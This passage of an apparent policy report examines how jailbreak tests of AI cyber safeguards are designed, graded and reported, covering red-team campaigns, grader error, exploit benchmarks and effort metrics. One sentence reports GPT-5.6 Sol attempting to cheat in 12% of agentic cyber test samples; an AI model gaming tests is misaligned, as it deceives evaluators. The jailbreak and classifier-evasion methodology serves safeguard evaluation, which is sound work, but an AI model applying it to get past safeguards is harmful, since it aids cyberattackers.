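There are few such experts, and two teams with the same amount of time may find different things. They also can't easily repeat their work exactly on a new version, because they have learned from the old one. Testers who return for every launch know the system well but may keep looking where they found something before. A public bounty programme, which pays people for jailbreaks, brings in a wider range of ideas. Anthropic finds that its bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle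 flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

Automated search uses software to generate and try attacks. It can cover far more variations than people can, and developers can run it again whenever they change the safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. But a search covers only the parts of the product it is connected to, so one that uses the chat interface will not find a fault in how another interface handles files. Automated search also needs an automatic way to score its attempts, and it may find answers that score well but would be useless to an attacker.

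OpenAI used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is about a month of computing on 1,000 chips. This is a serious effort, but the figure measures the computing used, not the share of possible attacks covered. A better search method might find more with a tenth of the computing, and GPU hours can't be sensibly converted into hours of expert work.

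AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own GPT-5.6 tests, so outside testers were still needed despite the automated search. However, OpenAI doesn't give dates for the search, so AISI may have found some of these jailbreaks before OpenAI made the fixes that the search prompted.

Most large campaigns combine the two approaches, as AISI and OpenAI's four private organisations did. It helps to report which approach found each jailbreak, because a bypass that took a specialist's insight is available to different attackers than one that took a large computing budget.

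### Who pays and who writes the requests

Developers often pay the private organisations that test their models. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company offers all third-party assessors compensation, either in money or as subsidised use of its models. Some decline it, and according to OpenAI, payment never depends on the results. That rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason not to upset the client. OpenAI classes red-teaming separately from these assessments, so the same terms may not have applied to the four organisations that tested GPT-5.6.

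AISI does not need money from developers, but it depends on them for access, which gives them some leverage over it too. Bounty programmes, by contrast, pay participants for showing that the safeguards failed, which gives them a reason to search hard but also to exaggerate what they found.

The developer often supplies the test requests as well. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on malicious cyber queries from OpenAI, and the private campaigns used fixed prompts and scoring rubrics. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote the offensive tasks it gave to outside companies, but AISI could choose how to test the safeguards.

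Developers have good reasons to choose the test requests themselves, since they know exactly what their policies prohibit. Anthropic also picked tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that if a model failed, the cause would probably be the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. But a developer cannot write requests for dangers it has not thought of, and it may have trained its classifiers on material similar to the requests it does write. A test on the developer's list is therefore less convincing when the safeguards hold than when they fail. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every query OpenAI had supplied, so nobody could object that an outsider had chosen unfair questions.

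Evaluators who write their own requests have to keep them private, or the developer could train on them before the next test. This is difficult with a closed model because every request goes through the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' privacy, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based solutions. OpenAI says it has provided zero data retention where assessors needed it, meaning that it does not store their traffic.

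That works for a capability test, but a developer has to see a successful jailbreak to fix it, and the requests reported to the developer are then no longer secret. A tester who wants to check the fix properly should withhold some equivalent requests.

### Who can publish the results

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential, so a tester under that contract who jailbreaks a model before launch needs OpenAI's written permission to publish the result. Another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a public version. They could try to reproduce a pre-release finding on the public version, but without the special access that may have helped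 them find it.

Several organisations have published reports after OpenAI's review, so the rules allow some outside publication. But under these rules, if a tester publishes nothing, that is poor evidence that it found nothing. Bounty programmes can also have their own confidentiality rules.

### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers change their safeguards during testing, often because of what the testers find. OpenAI changed its safeguards throughout the private tests of GPT-5.6 and says it mitigated all the testers' findings before launch. This is a good use of testing, but it means the length of the campaign overstates how long the final safeguards were tested. The testers had more than a month in total, but may have had only a few days with the safeguards that OpenAI released.

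OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's jailbreak, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its separate private campaigns. This is evidence that the safeguards stopped those attacks, but it does not independently confirm that they would stop AISI's attack or a new one.

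Anthropic avoided this problem with AISI by giving it the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Some of Anthropic's other testers instead attacked a stand-in, the older Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Anthropic says the stand-in in the public bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5, along with a probe trained on the same data but fitted to Opus 4.8.

A bypass of the shared classifier would probably also work on Fable 5. A bypass of the probe is less certain to transfer because the probe reads the model's activations. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The two Claude models may also refuse different requests. Using a stand-in lets a developer recruit more testers without giving them all the new model, but a failure to break the stand-in is only indirect evidence about the product.

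After Anthropic added the extra classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026, the launch tests no longer covered exactly what customers were using. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators should keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the test. For a safeguard test, the developer would also have to preserve the old classifiers and their settings, or they would be testing the old model with different safeguards.

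## Confirming that a jailbreak gives real cyber assistance

A transcript in which a model writes an exploit looks alarming, but the exploit may not run, the model may have given the same answer without the jailbreak, or the method may fail the next time someone tries it. Before calling it a confirmed jailbreak, a tester should check that:

- the developer's policy prohibits the output, and the model under test wrote it, not a weaker fallback model
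- the output is correct and an attacker could use it
- the result repeats in fresh sessions
- the same method works on other prohibited requests

A jailbreak that fails only the last check is real but narrow. Testers should also find out whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, because that affects how much the jailbreak matters.

### Grading the responses

A large test produces thousands of responses, so testers usually have another language model grade them. Recent studies have found that these graders often miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones.

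Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 responses and the same instructions for labelling each one as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three of the graders, all small models, caused most of the spread because they tended to label harmful answers as evasive when they were presented in a harmless-looking way. Without those three, the highest share was still about twice the lowest.

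One of the small graders labelled none of a second model's responses as compliant, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 of them as compliant. The small grader still agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader on 78% of the responses, because most were clear refusals. A grader can therefore have a high agreement rate without ever detecting a successful jailbreak. Publishing the number of responses under each label would reveal this problem without further testing.

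*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for this task caught 97.4% of the responses that people considered harmful, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless according to the human labels. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The implied attack success rate for the same responses was 45% according to people, 53% according to the classifier, and 36%, 8% and 3% according to the general-purpose models.

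Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This removes false alarms but cannot add back the harmful responses the grader missed. Precision also depends on what share of all responses are harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses, which caused limited error in a set where nearly half were harmful. If only 5% were harmful, the same classifier would report a success rate of about 20%. The error is worst for well-protected products, because almost all their responses are harmless.

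Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the tester counts a request as jailbroken if the grader flags any of 100 attempts. A model that never helps would then appear jailbroken on about 63% of requests. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In one comparison, an attack that generates many responses had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives.

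One study collected 6,642 responses that an automated grader had flagged as harmful, but human labellers judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other graders did little better than chance at telling the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Combining graders into a panel didn't solve the problem, because they often gave the same wrong answer. However, because one grader had already flagged every response, the harmless ones were probably unusually misleading, and the near-chance result likely overstates how badly graders do on ordinary transcripts.

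Human annotators also make mistakes. In one set of responses, Bin Safi's annotators found compliance in 27.1%, while the reference grader found it in 16.5%. Two annotators who labelled the same responses agreed on 85% in one set and 79% in the other. In a separate check of 80 responses, Gao found two cases where an annotator had missed harmful content because harmless text had been added to it.

These studies mostly graded responses from small or older models, and the requests covered many kinds of harm. They don't measure the error rate of the graders that OpenAI or AISI use in cyber tests, but they are a good reason to ask for that rate, measured against human labels on responses from the same test.

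### Checking that the answer works

A grader who only reads a response can judge whether the model tried to help, but often can't judge whether the help was useful. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge compliance, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. That makes sense for a test of refusals, but it overstates how much practical help an attacker received. Gao recounts earlier evidence, released with the 2024 grader StrongREJECT, that many apparently successful jailbreaks were "empty", meaning the model no longer refused but said little of use.

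In cybersecurity, testers can often check whether a jailbreak gives real assistance by running the model's code on an isolated copy of the target. Two benchmarks that OpenAI uses for jailbreaks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, work this way.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 vulnerabilities that were once present in 188 real software projects. The agent receives the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The grader runs this input on the program before and after the repair, and the agent succeeds only if the input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. This shows that the agent triggered the right flaw, and no language model has to judge the result.

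Crashing a program is still far short of breaking into a system. CyberGym covers memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so its scores are little evidence about attacks on websites, stolen passwords or movement through a company's network. In its main task, the agent also gets the rough location of the flaw, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find unknown flaws.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent can get beyond crashing a program. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives the agent the fix for each one. It scores 16 capabilities, starting with reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. The higher levels progress from limited control over memory inside V8's protective sandbox, to access to memory outside it, to redirecting the program and running code of the attacker's choice. The grader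 tests many of these capabilities with random values that change on every run, so an agent can't pass by claiming success or memorising an answer.

To calculate the overall score, OpenAI tests the model five times on each of the 41 flaws, credits every capability it shows in any run, and averages the share of the 16 capabilities credited per flaw. Only two of the 16 involve taking control of the program, so a model could score 87.5% without completing a single exploit. Because one success in five runs is enough for credit, the score reflects the model's best performance, which may be much better than what it does reliably.

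Even a test that runs the code needs protection against shortcuts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's agentic cyber tests. A tester should confirm that an exploit used the intended flaw rather than, for example, a mistake in the test environment. In its own open-ended search for new vulnerabilities, OpenAI treats crashes and error reports only as leads. It requires a reproducible result, control runs and proof from a separate verifier before accepting that the model has found something with a real security impact. The same standard would suit a jailbreak report that claims a new exploit.

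### When the jailbreak makes the model worse

A jailbroken model can comply fully and still give a worse answer than it would have given without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the maths refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

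More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models using harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the text in a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. The strongest automated attack in the study lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

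The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning, so it could be greater for cyberattacks, which need many dependent steps, than for quiz questions. In a preliminary test on long agentic biology tasks, Zhu and colleagues used a version of Opus 4.6 without its usual refusals and found an average loss of 40% across nine jailbreaks, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. They had adapted these jailbreaks from ones made for single questions, and a jailbreak designed for agents might cause a much smaller loss.

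An attacker will also choose the best jailbreak available, so the average loss of capability is a poor guide to risk. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume a jailbreak makes a model less capable unless they have tested that specific model, jailbreak and task. This advice is sensible for cyber tests, especially since the study's main results come from multiple-choice biology questions.

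### Repeating the result and trying other requests

A model's output is partly random, so the same request can be refused in one session and answered in the next. Because a single success might be luck, a tester should repeat the jailbreak in fresh sessions and send the same request without the jailbreak an equal number of times for comparison. If the request succeeds in 5 of 20 sessions with the jailbreak and 4 of 20 without it, there is little evidence that the jailbreak had any effect.

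Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. Five successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 47%. A jailbreak with a low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can retry, but every failure gives the developer another chance to notice. Similarly, OpenAI measures consistency in its capability tests partly because a model that succeeds reliably may avoid systems that look for repeated attempts.

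To test how broadly a jailbreak works, the tester should use requests that played no part in developing it, because it may work only on the examples used to refine it. The requests should also cover different kinds of task, since success on ten versions of the same malware request is little evidence that the jailbreak works for exploit writing. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every query that OpenAI supplied, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

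### The two-stage check of GPT-5.6

OpenAI checked private testers' jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in two stages. First, a jailbreak had to produce prohibited output on multiple examples, which graders scored against specific criteria. Jailbreaks that passed went on to longer tests such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, which take the model many steps. This order saves money because grading a few answers costs far less than running an agent through hundreds of tool calls.

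The first stage can discard jailbreaks that matter. A narrow method that reliably helps with one very dangerous task might fail on the other examples. A method that works only after a long build-up could also fail if the examples are short. Testers should therefore have an expert review any jailbreak that fails this stage but looks unusually serious before they drop it.

OpenAI published CyberGym results for the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found:

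| Safeguards | Jailbreak | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking off | No | 83.6% |
| Blocking off | Yes | 83.0% |
| On, before further mitigations | Yes | 10.0% |
| On, after further mitigations | Yes | 0% |

The 83.6% figure measures GPT-5.6 Sol's capability when nothing blocks it and the requests are undisguised. Since the model solved most tasks in this condition, its refusal training can't have prevented much of the work. The jailbreak was presumably needed mainly to get past the classifiers.

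The 83.0% shows that the jailbreak barely affected the model's ability. If OpenAI ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, the difference is about nine tasks, which could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the average loss in Anthropic's agentic biology test was 40%. The two tests used different tasks and models, and OpenAI reported its best jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's average includes some that greatly reduced the model's ability.

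The 10.0% measures what the attacker could complete with the safeguards running, so it is the first figure in the table that describes a successful attack on the protected system. The safeguards prevented about 88% of the work that the jailbroken model could otherwise do. A 10.0% success rate on the full benchmark would still yield about 150 working crash inputs. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, so these inputs could represent several hundred hours of skilled work.

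The share of individual requests that got past the safeguards could be much higher than 10.0%, because each task can take hundreds of tool calls and the attack has to survive all of them. Suppose a task takes 200 calls, a single block ends it, and each call has the same independent chance of getting through. For about 12% of otherwise solvable tasks to survive, nearly 99% of the calls would have to get past the safeguards. Real tasks don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a jailbreak that scores low on long tasks could still work very well on short ones.

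The 0% success rate shows that the additional mitigations stopped this jailbreak on these tasks. If OpenAI again ran all 1,507 tasks, the result would be strong evidence that the unchanged attack now succeeds on well under 1% of similar tasks. But OpenAI added the mitigations after seeing the attack, so a different jailbreak, or a modified version of this one, could have a much higher success rate.

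OpenAI reports that some of the universal jailbreaks AISI found let GPT-5.6 complete long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. They also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public offensive cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix those jailbreaks as well. The 0% attack success rate covers only the one attack from OpenAI's own search, so it is not the model's overall rate.

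It would help to know the score for plain requests with the final safeguards on. If that were also 0%, the safeguards would be blocking the tasks themselves, including reproducing known flaws, which defenders often need to do. If it were much higher, the safeguards would be reacting mainly to signs of the jailbreak.

### Comparing with what attackers already have

A jailbreak gives an attacker almost no extra help if a free model would have produced the same exploit on request. The counterfactual check tests this by attempting the same task with alternatives such as older models, open-weight models with their refusals removed, and ordinary hacking software. Each alternative gets the same tools, time and number of attempts. The attacker must be able to use the alternative in practice, so a weaker model that also refuses is a fair comparison only if its refusals are easy to get past.

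The biology results from Zhu and colleagues show that a jailbroken model can score either below or above a weaker model that hasn't been jailbroken. Claude Sonnet 4 is more capable than Haiku 4.5, but under the average jailbreak it scored lower on all five benchmarks than Haiku did when asked plainly. On one set of difficult science questions, Sonnet scored 51.4% and Haiku 64.6%. For such questions, an attacker using a typical jailbreak would have been better off with Haiku. But a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark, so an attacker would have gained something by jailbreaking Opus instead of using Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

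Whether a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol gives more help than the earlier GPT-5.5 depends on the task. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives GPT-5.5 a CyberGym score of 81.8%. The jailbroken Sol scored 1.2 percentage points higher with blocking off, and the test set-ups may have differed, so a high CyberGym score under a jailbreak is weak evidence of a gain over GPT-5.5. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the previously unknown flaws that Sol discovered. But OpenAI describes another flaw that GPT-5.5 could use only to crash a program, while Sol used it to gain some control over the program's memory. A check against GPT-5.5 that counted only crashes would have missed this difference.

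The comparison should also include conventional tools. Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz, which feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs, originally found every vulnerability in CyberGym. But this kind of testing can be slow, and Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for it to reveal a vulnerability in the projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. A jailbroken model that triggers the same flaw in an afternoon saves the attacker a lot of time, even though existing software could also find the flaw.

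Any alternative compared with the jailbroken model must start with the same information. Suppose a jailbroken model searches a large program and finds a subtle flaw. If the tester then shows a weaker model the relevant function and asks what is wrong with it, the weaker model may give the same answer. This shows that it can recognise the flaw, but not that it could have found it. CyberGym tests these situations separately, with one setting that provides only the code and a main task that adds a description of the flaw. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 also involved a comparison with weaker models.

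If a published exploit was in a model's training data, a jailbreak may only retrieve something the attacker could have looked up. OpenAI was concerned about this contamination when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so it built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra still completed exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, so memorisation probably does not explain its whole advantage.

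The result of a counterfactual check can become outdated within months. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models on ExploitBench. Only GPT-5.5 ran code of its choice, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own command-line tool. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws in the standard set-up. A jailbreak that obtained one of those exploits from Mythos Preview would have offered a large gain over the public models of the time. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Sol was on general sale by then, so an attacker who could get past its safeguards might have gained much less from the same exploit. Anthropic's draft severity scale has a separate score for capability gain, and an assessor using it should record the date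 and the models compared.

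## Measuring how hard a jailbreak is to find

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. When every system has a jailbreak, finding one doesn't help compare them, so evaluators try to measure how much effort it took. Some count expert hours, money or compute. Others fix a budget of attempts and report how often attacks succeed within it. Each measure leaves out part of the effort, and the ranking of two models can change with the measure or the budget.

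### Expert hours

Expert hours are easy to understand, and they include the human insight that other units miss. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses them for its best-known safeguard finding. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system, and over 7 hours for another that came out six months later, which is about 40 times as long. The PDF version from the UK AI Security Institute charts three more comparisons:

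| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Misuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Biological |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | Biological |
| Two kinds of request to one model | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) | Both |
| An open-weight and a closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | Not stated |

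The 40-fold rise and the tenfold gap between developers were both measured on biological requests, so neither is direct evidence about cyber misuse. The 10-minute figure for non-biological requests might cover cyberattacks, but AISI doesn't say which requests it used. News coverage can blur the distinction. Computer Weekly reported the rise from minutes to hours and then turned to "other matters pertaining to cyber security", which implied that the jailbreak figure was also about cyber security.

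AISI says that progress has been much more limited outside biology, and that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so the 40-fold figure would probably overstate how well 2025 models resisted cyber misuse. Later tests measured cyber misuse directly. For example, AISI needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

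Even within biology, the 40-fold figure compares two kinds of work. The expert found and applied a publicly known weakness to break the older system, but had to invent a complex attack for the newer one, and that attack was slightly less effective (89% success against 98%). Ten minutes is a realistic estimate for an attacker when a working method is already public, but it doesn't show how long it would have taken to break the older system without one. AISI also doesn't name the systems or say whether the same developer made both. Since two recent models from different developers differed tenfold, part of the rise could be due to AISI's choice of systems.

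In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies (2025) presented the same times and called them "a pretty rough metric". Like AISI's report, he credits companies' investment in defences rather than smarter models, citing the weak link between capability and resistance. That comparison measures resistance by the average success rate of attacks rather than by time, and it covers a range of harmful requests, so it isn't specifically a cyber result either. Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) offer some support for Davies's view in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, finding that larger models are not consistently more robust unless developers train them explicitly for safety.

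Expert hours also exclude automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) using a custom algorithm to send one system thousands of automated questions. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an expert spends an hour setting up a search that then runs all weekend, the expert time is one hour, but an attacker without the software or computing budget could not do the same. Reports of expert hours should therefore also state the automated effort, the testers' experience and access, any existing methods they started from, and how well the finished jailbreak worked.

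### Why hours fall, and how far to trust one team's figure

A jailbreak that takes seven hours to invent may take ten minutes to try on the next model. Testers also keep their software and their knowledge of how a developer builds its safeguards. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have made progress.

A fall in the hours needed to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that safeguards have become weaker, because the testers may have improved. Suppose a team needs 8 hours to break a product in spring and 6 hours to break its successor in autumn. If the team's autumn methods would have broken the spring version in 2 hours, the safeguards have become three times as hard to break, even though the published figure fell by a quarter. A rise in hours is easier to interpret, because a team that returns with the same access rarely gets worse. To separate changes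 in the testers' skill from changes in the safeguards, testers can also run their current methods on the old version, or have a new team work alongside the returning one.

Search time also depends on luck, so a single search gives only a rough estimate of how hard a jailbreak is to find. If a tester has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, one search that takes 7 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. Under the same assumption, the search times for two equally strong systems, each searched once, would differ by a factor of 10 or more in about 18% of comparisons, and by a factor of 40 or more in about 5%.

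AISI doesn't say how many searches each figure is based on. If there was only one per system, the 40-fold gap is hard to explain by luck alone, but luck could much more easily explain the tenfold gap between developers. Luck may affect real searches less than this suggests, since experts try their most promising ideas first. The newer system also required a new attack, which is separate evidence that it was stronger.

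The time one expert needs to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to how soon someone will break a product after its release, because many people search at once. If the average search takes 70 hours and 100 equally skilled people start together, the first success will come after about 42 minutes on average, and the finder may publish the method. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend that testing continue after release. In their proposal, the red team may look for jailbreaks online and even buy them, as an attacker could.

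Clymer and colleagues also want a separate effort curve for each tester, so readers can see how much the testers differ. They recommend a varied group, because people with similar backgrounds may all miss the same weakness. Motivation also matters, because a bored tester takes longer, which makes the safeguards look stronger. Their paid testers earn a bonus for success and hold no shares in the developer, and the developer drops testers who do much worse than their colleagues.

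Scores need a separate adjustment for account bans. In Clymer and colleagues' design, testers keep their accounts but learn when the developer would have banned them, and each such ban adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add for each ban by finding ways to get new accounts. For example, if a tester takes 6 hours and triggers 12 bans, and a new account takes 3 hours to get, the attack would take a real user 42 hours.

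Some testers start with deliberate advantages. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the blocking thresholds, because real attackers might put in far more effort than testers do. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the hours testers need then don't convert directly into the hours attackers would need. The paper says that relating the difficulty of a jailbreak to overall risk needs more research.

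### Reporting the cost of an attack as well as its frequency

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate shows how often attacks work but not how much effort they take. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. The first complies immediately, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models a 100% success rate, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

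Traditional computer security measures how hard a system is to break by its work factor, the computation an adversary needs to break it. A defender who can't make an attack impossible can still deter people by making it take more effort than the result is worth.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure computing in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 300-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 4 trillion. They add up the operations used by the target, by any model that helps write the attack, and by the automated judge. They plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computing used per request. They use this curve to calculate the computing needed to succeed on half the requests and the attacker's average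 success per unit of computing.

One experiment compared versions of the same model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger version took 20 times as much computation to break with a compute-intensive attack, but only 2.8 times as much with a lighter one. To succeed on half the requests to the larger model, an attacker needed about 400 trillion operations with the intensive attack and 23 trillion with the lighter one. A test that used only the intensive attack would have overstated the computation needed to break the larger model by a factor of about 17.

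The computing needed to find a jailbreak also varied by subject. In one model with extra safety training, it differed about fivefold between categories, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. The extra training even made attacks on cybercrime requests more successful per unit of computing. An average over all subjects would hide these differences, so a cyber test should report the computing needed for cyber requests separately.

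These numbers come from ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the attackers had at most ten attempts per request. The study used three kinds of attack, adapted none of them to a particular defence, and relied on an automated judge, which makes mistakes. The results therefore don't show what it costs to break a commercial product with classifiers and account bans. The case for reporting cost is still convincing because it doesn't depend on model size.

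Computation is harder to use as a unit for closed models, because outsiders usually don't know how many operations an answer takes. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting calls to the target model, with each response it generates counted as one call. Testers can observe these calls directly, and every extra call gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. The paper separately counts calls to any model that helps the attacker, because these don't expose the attacker in the same way.

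Call counts are also incomplete. One ready-made attack needed at most eight calls per request and succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, but that count leaves out the work of designing the attack. Calls differ in price, too, and a long agentic task may need hundreds of them. For a cyber test, it seems better to report calls, computing and expert hours separately than to combine them into one number.

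A dollar figure is the obvious way to combine the salaries, accounts and computing needed to find a jailbreak. Readers can compare it with what an attacker might have, such as the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice. But computing prices change, and a criminal with stolen accounts doesn't pay the list price. Evaluators who publish a figure should state what it includes, whose prices it uses and the date of those prices.

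Average cost can also make a jailbreak look cheaper to find than it is. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides the total spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found, but warns that an attacker needs only one and that many of those found may be variants of each other. Suppose a team spends $9,000 finding a jailbreak and another $1,000 producing 99 variants. The average is $100 per jailbreak, but an attacker starting from nothing would have to spend about $9,000.

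### Success rates within a fixed budget

A success rate is useful for comparing many models quickly, provided that testers use the same requests, budget and attacks. But the same rate can describe very different results. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on each of 100 tasks, and 1% of the 10,000 attempts succeed. All 100 successes might come from one badly protected task, or one attack might have succeeded on each task. The attacks would have broken 1% of the tasks in the first case and 100% in the second.

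The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken. Attempts to get cyber help rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still find a jailbreak in most scenarios. The share of scenarios is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, while the share of attempts is more relevant for one who expects a ban after a few failures.

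Rankings of both attacks and safeguards can reverse as the budget grows. He et al. compared two attacks on a small open model. With 5 calls per request, the first attack had a success rate of 60.5% and the second 43.5%. With 100 calls, the first reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%. In one of Ehghaghi et al.'s comparisons, a model with extra safety training resisted attacks less well than the original at small budgets but better at large ones. Publishing a curve of success rates at every budget would show such reversals and require no extra testing, because testers already have the data.

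A reported rate should also come with a description of the grader and the test conditions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used graders and notes that they define success differently, which makes rates from separate studies hard to compare. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a model's resistance can change with its operating state, so one test in the default state may miss weaknesses.

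### What "none found" supports

Suppose testers draw 200 attacks at random from a defined set and all fail. If a share *p* of the set worked, the chance of drawing 200 failures would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the set works. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives about the same limit. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this shortcut, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

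With a bound of 1.5%, as many as 150 attacks in a set of 10,000 might work, and an attacker needs only one. To be 95% confident that none of them works, the testers would have to try 9,500 of the 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks were drawn at random and differ in substance. Two hundred rewordings of one idea provide much less evidence than 200 separate ideas. It further assumes that the grader detects every success. FAR.AI's grader missed 24.7% of the true successes in a sample from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a similar miss rate here would raise the bound from 1.5% to about 2%.

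Trying each attack only once adds another uncertainty. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each prompt ten times and scored the answers. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. An attack that fails once may therefore succeed when repeated, so a bound based on single tries doesn't cover an attacker who tries the same attack again.

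The same reasoning applies to time. If a team searches for 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, it can be 95% confident that similar testers would find at most one per 1,000 hours on average. But users of a popular model could spend 10,000 hours attacking it within days. If they were as skilled as the testers, they might find up to ten jailbreaks on average. Most would be less skilled, but some would try ideas that the testers never had.

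Evaluators should include failed searches when they calculate the average time to a jailbreak. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method keeps each failed search in the data as "not found within this budget". Suppose three testers succeed after 2, 4 and 9 hours, and two others give up after 20. The average for the successful testers is 5 hours. The other two would have needed at least 20 hours each, so the average for all five is at least 11.

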